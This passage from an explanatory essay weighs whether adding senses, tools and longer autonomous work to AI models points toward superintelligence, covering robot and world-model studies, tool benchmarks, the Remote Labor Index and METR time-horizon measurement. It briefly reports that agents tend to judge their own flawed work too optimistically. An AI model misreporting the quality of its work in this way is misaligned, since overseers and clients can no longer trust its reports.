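The reverse experiment makes this explanation more plausible. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) started with a model that scored 3.6 on a test of agents that must combine sound, images and tools. Training on examples with sound and images raised the score to 13.3, and training on text alone raised it to 13.1. At this scale, practice in reasoning seems to matter more than whether the training problems use text, sound or images.

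### Knowledge of the physical world

PaLM-E is the classic evidence that training on pictures and text can help a robot. Driess and colleagues gave it only 320 examples of each of two planning tasks, in which a simulated robot had to grasp and stack objects. A version trained on those examples alone succeeded in 30.6 and 32.9 percent of attempts on the two tasks. When they added web images, captions and data from other robots, success rose to 74.1 and 74.6 percent. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the full mixture.

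This is much stronger transfer than Gato showed, but only in planning. PaLM-E chose among skills that other software could already perform, so the result provides little evidence about whether training on web images helps a robot learn to grip. An encoder designed to represent separate objects in three dimensions did better, with 82.5 and 76.2 percent, without any web-scale visual data, so a suitable design can evidently replace a great deal of general training.

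Tong and colleagues tested something closer to physical prediction. Their model received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written as text, then predicted the next view. To plan a route, software proposed 120 sequences of moves and selected those whose predicted final view was closest to a picture of the goal. Training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another experiment, increasing navigation data beyond 1 percent of the training gave almost no further benefit. Ordinary video supplied most of what the model needed to predict how a scene changes as a camera moves.

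Such a system is a simple world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. It learned about views along a path, but the experiment did not require it to learn how heavy a box is or whether a shelf will hold.

### Spiegel's and LeCun's objections

Critics doubt that adding modalities will ever give a model an understanding of the world. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, June 2025) that AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, and that such problems cannot be reduced to manipulating symbols. He notes that a person can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way.

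He thinks that language models rely on many shortcuts. Researchers could read the state of an Othello board from inside a model trained only on lists of moves, which looked like evidence of a world model. Later work found that the model relied on rules such as "if B4 has not appeared before A4, then B4 is empty", which don't hold in every game. Training to predict the next token rewards any rule that helps predict it, and shortcuts are often easier to learn than a model of the world.

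Spiegel argues that adding senses does not solve this problem. Developers divide experience into text, images and actions, train parts of the system separately, then try to join them in a shared space of vectors. But a picture can have many correct captions, an instruction can be carried out correctly through many different movements, and much of the meaning stays in the separate parts that decode the vectors. There is also no collection of physical experience comparable to the text on the web. He would prefer one perception system for everything a model sees, including writing, and one action system for everything it does, with the distinctions between modalities emerging through interaction with the world.

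Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, but he proposes a different remedy. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he put a world model at the center of the design. An encoder summarizes the present situation as a state s, a predictor estimates the next state that would follow from an action a,

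ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)),

and the agent searches for the actions whose predicted outcome best meets its goals. He wants the prediction to concern the summary and not every pixel, because much of what a camera records, such as the motion of leaves, is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

Meta tried this on robots in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and Meta reported that it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 percent of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the task is much simpler than untying a knot. The project also suggests that LeCun's disagreement with the path argument is narrower than Spiegel's. LeCun and the multimodal developers both expect models to learn a great deal from video, but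 they disagree about what the network should predict.

The navigation experiment, which LeCun co-authored, blurs even that difference. Its network generates language in the ordinary way, token by token, but for images it usually predicts an encoder's summary of the next frame instead of the raw pixels.

Some of the evidence on fusion counts against Spiegel. Shukor and colleagues found that native early-fusion models perform roughly as well as models with separate encoders, but they should perform clearly better if separate encoders were the main obstacle. The study measured prediction error, however, which Spiegel would say is the wrong test. Chameleon also uses a visual direction to follow written instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the senses stay separate.

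A more basic reply is that a system should be judged by its behavior, however it produces that behavior. The definitions of superintelligence in the previous section concern how well a system performs, and none requires it to reach its answers as a person would. If a model could plan the repair of any car, including cars nobody had written about, it would be strange to rate it lower because its internal rules were untidy. Spiegel anticipates this reply and answers that we should be suspicious when a model's predictions reflect its training data better than the world that produced the data.

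That is a fair answer, but it makes the dispute one about behavior after all. Shortcuts should fail on cases unlike the training data, and researchers can look for those failures. BabyVision found many of them. The same Gemini model that scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, could not reliably follow a line. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a model could get 42.9 percent on MMMU without seeing the pictures. Spiegel's suspicion will look right if newer models close such gaps only on the published tests, but if they also close them on new tests, it will be hard to say what understanding they still lack.

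His standard also includes physical work, which most definitions of superintelligence leave out. An AI might fail that standard because it can't do a physical task such as tying a knot, yet still think better than every scientist.

### How much of the first premise holds

On this evidence, a new sense greatly widens the range of work a model can do but adds little to how well it reasons. Superintelligence has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks, and a model that cannot see a chart or a screen would fail a large share of office jobs, so vision is probably necessary for the path argument. But for new modalities to take a model beyond human experts, the argument also needs the model's reasoning to improve each time it gains a sense, and that does not follow from the wider range of work. Apart from a modest and noisy gain in spatial reasoning, text ability held steady or fell slightly in the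 controlled comparisons.

Most of those comparisons used small models, with no more than a few billion active parameters. As models got larger, the spatial benefit grew in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and the damage to language shrank in PaLM-E. Both trends support the premise. A company could settle how far they go by training two frontier models, identical except that one is trained without images, but this would be expensive.

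## What tools and longer autonomous work add

The other half of the argument's first premise is that tools contribute to general ability. Their contribution is easier to measure than vision's because developers can switch a tool off and test the same model without it, whereas they have to build vision into a model during training.

### One task through the agent loop

Suppose a user gives an agent a spreadsheet and asks which of three suppliers has raised its price the most since 2024. The scaffold puts the question into the context, together with a description of each tool and the format for calling it.

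1. The model writes a call to read the first rows of the file. The scaffold detects the call, opens the file and adds the rows to the context.
2. The model runs again on the longer text. Now that the context includes the column names, it writes a short program to compute each supplier's percentage increase. The scaffold runs the program, which stops with an error because someone typed one price as "$47" instead of 47.
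3. The scaffold adds the error message to the context. The model writes a second version that strips out dollar signs, and this one works. Supplier A went from $80 to $92 (15 percent), B from $40 to $47 (17.5 percent) and C from $125 to $140 (12 percent).
4. The model answers "supplier B" and makes no further call. The scaffold treats this as the end of the task and shows the user the answer.

The model ran four times with the same parameters, and only the context changed. A task that takes days repeats the same loop many more times.

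The code interpreter provided exact arithmetic, which a language model can get wrong when it predicts the digits itself. It also provided feedback through an error message that revealed something unexpected about the file. A search engine adds facts more recent than the training data, and saved files serve as memory. When a long session fills the context window, many agents replace the record with a summary, which may leave out why an earlier repair failed. GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes and search its earlier context in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

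But running the program could not establish which measure the user meant, though it would have computed either one correctly. C's price rose by $15, more than A's or B's, so C is the right answer if the user meant dollars. The model also has to decide when to call a tool, whether to rely on the result and when to stop.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator helps with mathematics and a browser helps with factual questions, so their benefits are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such benefits into a common unit, the amount of computation used in training. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score once it has a tool. Let C′ be the computation that a similar model would need to reach the same score without the tool. Then

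compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the tool raised the score as much as five times the training would have.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and learning to use the tools added only about 0.1 percent. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Toolformer outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests was more than

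(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

This is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3. On a different set of questions, it beat a model with about seven times its training. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translator, so its gain there was a factor of about 1.

These figures are dated because they come from models far weaker than today's. Davidson and colleagues also looked at other techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as better prompts and choosing the best of many answers. Most had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Some techniques required much more computation per answer. LATS, a programming agent, had a gain above 10 but used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

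A gain of 20 in arithmetic is worth much less than 20 times the training, because more training improves a model at nearly everything. A very high gain may also mean that training does little to improve scores on that test. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of 1,200,000 for one combination of techniques by fitting a simple trend line to a mathematics model's scores, and they considered some of the estimates they got this way implausibly high. If a model can't do a task without the tool, the gain can't be expressed as a meaningful number. For example, a language model can run a chemistry experiment only when it is connected to laboratory equipment.

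### Exams with and without tools

A more recent comparison comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. An online summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could search the web, open pages, run code and condense its own context during the test. The scores below come from R&D World (2026) and the AI software company Vellum. Opus, Fable and Mythos are versions of Claude. The last column gives the gain from tools as a share of the questions the model missed without them.

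| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 | 14% |
| Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10% |

In general, the better a model did alone, the less the tools added. Tools also corrected a smaller share of the stronger models' misses, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain the pattern. The stronger models may have already learned much of what a search would find, and the questions they still missed may have needed reasoning that a search can't supply.

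The next release raised the score about twice as much as adding tools to Fable 5.1 had. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new model 74.2 percent with tools, 8.6 points above Fable 5.1's 65.6 percent. Unless Anthropic also made the tools much better, most of the improvement came from the model.

### Does the ability belong to the tool?

A calculator does arithmetic for a model without making the model itself any better at arithmetic. But the supplier task also required the model to choose what to calculate, which a calculator can't do. If an accountant with the same calculator does worse work than the AI, the difference must come from something other than the calculator.

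The objection is weaker for a proof checker, which is software that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. It does not find the steps. Proof checkers had existed for decades before Fable 5.2 produced its formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. What they contribute is a reliable way to pick out a success. Suppose that each attempt at a proof has a 1 percent chance of being right, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

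1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

The checker finds the correct proof among the model's 300 candidates, so nobody has to read the rest. Without the checker, the model would have no dependable way to choose among them.

Using a tool to check training data can also leave a lasting improvement in the model. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model learned to program from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5 to 21.5 percent when it learned from unchecked solutions, and to 38.2 percent when a code interpreter had first confirmed that the solutions worked.

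The objection is strongest when the tool is a search engine. If a web page contains the answer, most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the page. Mythos Preview's testers therefore blocked sources known to discuss the exam, and had another model look for cases where the agent had still found an answer in such a source. They marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. Search might also let a model combine facts that nobody had put together, but a system far beyond the best experts would have to find answers that no page contains.

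### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that AI developers could make large gains by removing simple limits on what models could do, such as a lack of tools or memory. He called this "unhobbling". He expected it to turn chatbots into agents that looked like "drop-in remote worker replacements", and thought AI might then automate AI research itself.

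Unhobbling was one of three trends in his forecast. The abstract of a talk he gave that year, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), says that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. That is a factor of about 3.2 each, or about 10 combined. The abstract gives no rate for unhobbling, and it is hard to see what the rate would be, since a developer can give a model its first web browser only once. Treating the resulting jump as part of a yearly trend assumes that removing some other limit next year will help as much.

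That assumption has some support, because one technique can build on another. Researchers improved a model's mathematics by training a second model, a verifier, to pick the best of many solutions. A later team trained the verifier to judge each step, not just the final answer, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that this gave a further gain of about 8x.

The same tool may also help a stronger model more. When Anthropic let models keep notes in files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This seems to conflict with the exam results. The difference may be that notes on a long game let a model learn from its own experience, whereas a search during an exam mostly supplies facts it might already know. If so, tools could keep adding a good deal on long tasks even as they help less on short questions.

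Other gains from scaffolding are temporary because later models can do the same tasks without it. Earlier versions of Claude needed a complicated helper program to play Pokémon, but Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed using only raw screen images. Adding the helper's old benefit to the new model's ability would count the same gain twice. Unhobbling has continued since 2024, but it does not add a fixed amount each year, and some of it only makes possible earlier what a better model would have done without help.

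### The Remote Labor Index

The best test of Aschenbrenner's remote worker uses jobs that freelancers have already done. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mainly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private so that developers can't train on them.

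Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. They judge whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and nearly finished work gets no credit. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Those it completed were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Across the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the products, missing parts in 35.7 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6 percent. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. More tools did not always help. GPT-5 passed 1.7 percent of projects when it worked by typing commands, but only 0.8 percent with a scaffold that let it operate a desktop.

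By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous set-up than the original. Each agent had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticized its work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In 13 months the best agents went from passing one project in 40 to two in five.

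Better scaffolds account for some of this, but probably not most of it. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, although it had a larger budget ($150 per project instead of $50) because it cost more to run.

The index measures whether an AI can equal one experienced freelancer, which is far below any definition of superintelligence. It also leaves out work that requires talking with the client or belonging to a team, so an agent could pass every project and still be bad at such work. The research institute Epoch AI tested some of what is missing by giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the results for six models on 11 tasks as "not yet". The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average, according to Hong, Burnham and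 Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that those two newer models also fell short of the standard expected of an employee, as did the four others tested.

### Computer use

Agents can now complete most short desktop tasks. In August 2026, Fable 5 completed 86 percent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a widely used benchmark (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026). The benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. According to Epoch AI, it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints each.

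Developers usually report the partial score, the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9 percent on a modified version of the test but fully completed only 41.7 percent of the tasks, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. An employer may care more about full completion, since a form with one wrong entry can be as useless as a blank one. Fable 5.2 has since reached a partial score of 89.3 percent on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks, the best pass rates listed by Snorkel AI are 47.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9 percent for Fable 5.2.

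### How errors compound

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of finishing n steps is

P = pⁿ.

Suppose an agent must get every step of a task right and its errors are independent. With 99 percent reliability per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. With 99.9 percent reliability, it finishes a 100-step task about 90 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37 percent of the time. To finish a task of n steps half the time, it needs an error rate of roughly 0.69/n, or 0.7 percent for 100 steps and 0.07 percent for 1,000. Under these assumptions, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can handle. A reliability improvement that is barely noticeable on short tasks can therefore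 add a lot to a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

Real errors are not independent. Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 percent of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 77.9 percent, it would have completed only about 0.1 percent (0.779²⁷). Its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, either because those tasks were harder or because one early mistake made it fail many later checkpoints.

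Nor does every error ruin a task. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the fraction of errors that the agent notices and repairs. The chance of success becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If e is 1 percent and the agent repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of steps do lasting damage, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. The chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Repairs take extra steps, but these hardly change the result because the agent is likely to make only about one error in 100 steps.

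An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can still undo it. In the supplier example, the "$47" caused an error message, which made the mistake easy to fix. If the program had silently skipped that row, it would have left supplier B out of the comparison, and the model would have named A with no sign of an error. An agent that notices it has sent a payment to the wrong account may still be unable to get the money back.

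The Remote Labor Index tests used a critic to try to catch more errors. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and results improved when a second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision. But AI critics still miss many errors. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Catching this required inspecting the 3D file. An automated judge that the Center built to replace its human evaluators passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25 percent.

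The Center found that the models' success rates on remote-work projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. If compounding errors were the main obstacle, success rates should have fallen. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, so this doesn't show that errors fail to compound. It does suggest that many of the remaining failures happen because the models lack particular skills, and that greater endurance would not fix them.

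## Whether capability can be measured on one scale

The argument's second premise is that the gains described so far lie on one scale that extends to superintelligence. People who accept it often have one of two charts in mind. One shows AI capability rising in a nearly straight line, and the other shows it curving upward so steeply that the latest models are far above all earlier ones. The charts cover many of the same models and years, so the height of the line cannot represent an amount of intelligence on both.

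### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have finished a hundredth of a second ahead of the runner-up, who may have finished ten minutes ahead of the next person. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Calendar years form an interval scale, because the 1990s lasted as long as the 2000s. But the year 2000 was not "twice" the year 1000, since the count starts from an arbitrary date. A ratio scale has both equal intervals and a true zero, so a 10-kilogram suitcase is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram one.

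A ranking is enough to say that this year's best model is better than last year's. Saying that progress is speeding up means comparing the sizes of two gaps, which requires an interval scale. Saying that one model is "ten times more capable" than another requires a ratio scale.

Benchmark scores are a ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, but not for ability. A student who gets eight answers right on a ten-question arithmetic test isn't twice as good at mathematics as one who gets four. If the last two questions come from a university course, getting from eight to ten could take longer than getting from zero to eight.

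### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score about zero on a hard one, and strong models all score about 100 percent on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a capability index, a single score for each model that they fitted to its results on many tests. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that

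score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores σ(0), or 50 percent. A model 2 units above the difficulty scores σ(2), or 88 percent, and one 1 unit below scores σ(−1), or 27 percent. If the slope were 2, the second and third models would score 98 and 12 percent, so a steeper benchmark separates models more sharply but over a narrower range.

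The formula can also compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark of difficulty 0, which gives it a capability of 0. Model B scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on a hard one, so B's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty must both be 2. The formula then predicts that A, which has not been tested on the hard benchmark, would score 12 percent on it.

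Real scores never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions came closest to 1,324 actual scores from 179 models. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's public version of the scale puts GPT-5 at about 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't show that GPT-5 is "66 percent more capable" than GPT-4.

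### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, takes three seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run much faster takes eight hours.

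To get these times, METR had skilled programmers, security specialists and machine-learning engineers try the tasks. They averaged about five years of relevant experience but had no special knowledge of the project they worked on. The study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded at it. Very long tasks are expensive to time, so METR often estimates their length. When it enlarged the collection in January 2026, it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

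AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length t:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

The slope β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, because when t equals h the formula gives σ(0), which is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon, the task length at which the same curve gives 80 percent success, is about a fifth as long. So a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour should succeed at about half of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 17 seconds or less.

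AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors, uses Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes as its example. The figure doesn't measure how long the model worked, since it might finish in minutes. It also doesn't show that the model could do everything a programmer does in nearly five hours, because the tasks come with clear instructions and need little background.

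In March 2025 the best time horizon was about 50 minutes. Within a year METR put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR's update of November 20, 2026 includes tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and it found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

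Estimates of a model's time horizon depend on the tasks used to measure it. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models had not changed, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent.

### Why one chart is straight and the other curved

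The index and the time horizon turn out to be closely related. Ho and colleagues compared models that had both kinds of score and found that, with the horizon in minutes,

horizon ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58).

This means adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about three hours. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months. The fit is good but not perfect (R² = 0.85). The index is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, so the index's straight line and the horizon's steep curve show much the same progress on different scales. METR's own results can be plotted either way. The percentage of its tasks that the best models complete has risen along fairly straight lines, by about six percentage points with each doubling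 of the horizon.

Critics of both measures argue that neither is a true interval scale of capability. Treating the time horizon as one leads to the stranger conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of capability, that rise of 426 minutes would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the two releases were only two and a half months apart, and that the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the 80 percent horizon, the rise was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But better measurement would not remove this problem, because each doubling of a quantity adds as much as all its earlier growth.

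The exponential growth in AI time horizons may come partly from how human working time increases with difficulty. Harder problems tend to take a person several times as long, and a less able person tends to need some multiple of an expert's time. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, though few would conclude that the staff were 18 times as intelligent. If human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, an AI that improves by equal steps of difficulty will show an exponentially growing horizon.

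Taking the logarithm of AI time horizons doesn't produce a proper interval scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

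The index has a different weakness. Its intervals depend on the choice of σ, which counts a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark the same as a rise from 50 to 73. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well but space the models differently. Replacing each model's index score with its rank hardly changes the chart (the correlation is about 0.97). Much of that similarity comes from how evenly the models happen to be spread, but it also means that the data are much better evidence for the models' order than for the distances between them.

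A defender of the exponential could answer that time is a sensible unit because employers pay for labor by the hour, so an AI that can do twice as much unbroken work might be worth twice as much. That claim about economic value needs its own evidence. While horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of working programmers found that AI made them anywhere from about 20 percent slower to about 20 percent faster.

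### How new tests tilt the axis

Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but they may share a flaw, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Developers began training models to reason at about the time that researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multistep problems. If an index averages vision and coding equally, a model that gains four points in coding and none in vision rises by two. If nine-tenths of the tests are about coding, the same model rises by 3.6. The Epoch index is not a plain average, but the choice of tests affects it in a similar way. The newer benchmarks also separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones.

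METR's time horizon has a break in a similar place, between its shortest tasks, which take a single step, and its longer ones, which take many steps in a row. Because errors compound, raising a model's reliability on each step from 95 to 97 percent adds only two points to its score on single-step tasks but lifts its score on 20-step tasks from 36 to 54 percent. Steady improvement will therefore look like a sudden jump as models move from single-step tasks to longer ones.

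Fitting one curve to both short and long tasks can also lower a model's score when its performance improves. Changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every short task it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25 percent, because the new curve is steeper and crosses the 50 percent line at a shorter task length. This makes the horizon poorly suited to measuring small differences in capability.

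The speed-up may still be real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports an acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so its results might not show a change that did happen. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

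### "5000 times more capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's 80 percent time horizons with a doubling time of seven months and projects that AI in 2030 will be about 5000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. The paper adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. That caveat is fair, but it only concerns which tasks the number covers. The problem with reading these figures literally is that a ratio of time horizons is not necessarily a ratio of capability.

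The paper's two multiples imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. The paper also cites a test of general intelligence on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, about twice as high. The meaning of "capable" doesn't determine which figure is correct.

The projection sounds like superintelligence when it is worded as "5000 times more capable", but not when the same forecast is given in working time or on the index. METR first estimated GPT-4's 50 percent horizon at 5.4 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon would have been about one minute, and 5000 times that is roughly 90 hours. The projection is therefore that by 2030 an AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two working weeks. On the index, by Ho and colleagues' formula, a 5000-fold increase is 2.3 units, or about 2.2 times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

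### Sudden abilities

A similar dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear all at once. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On some arithmetic problems, models scored near zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities do arrive this way, a scale built from today's scores might not predict the next one.

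In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps mostly come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the grader accepts only a perfect answer, the score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Partial credit for each digit would show steady progress. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They also made abilities seem to emerge in simple image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

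All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, though perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plots scores against how well each model predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, even with smoother scoring. All-or-nothing scores also often matter more in practice, since a bank transfer with nine of ten account digits right goes to the wrong account. Useful abilities can therefore arrive suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth, so a jump in usefulness doesn't show that anything sudden happened inside the model.

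### Can the human timings be trusted?

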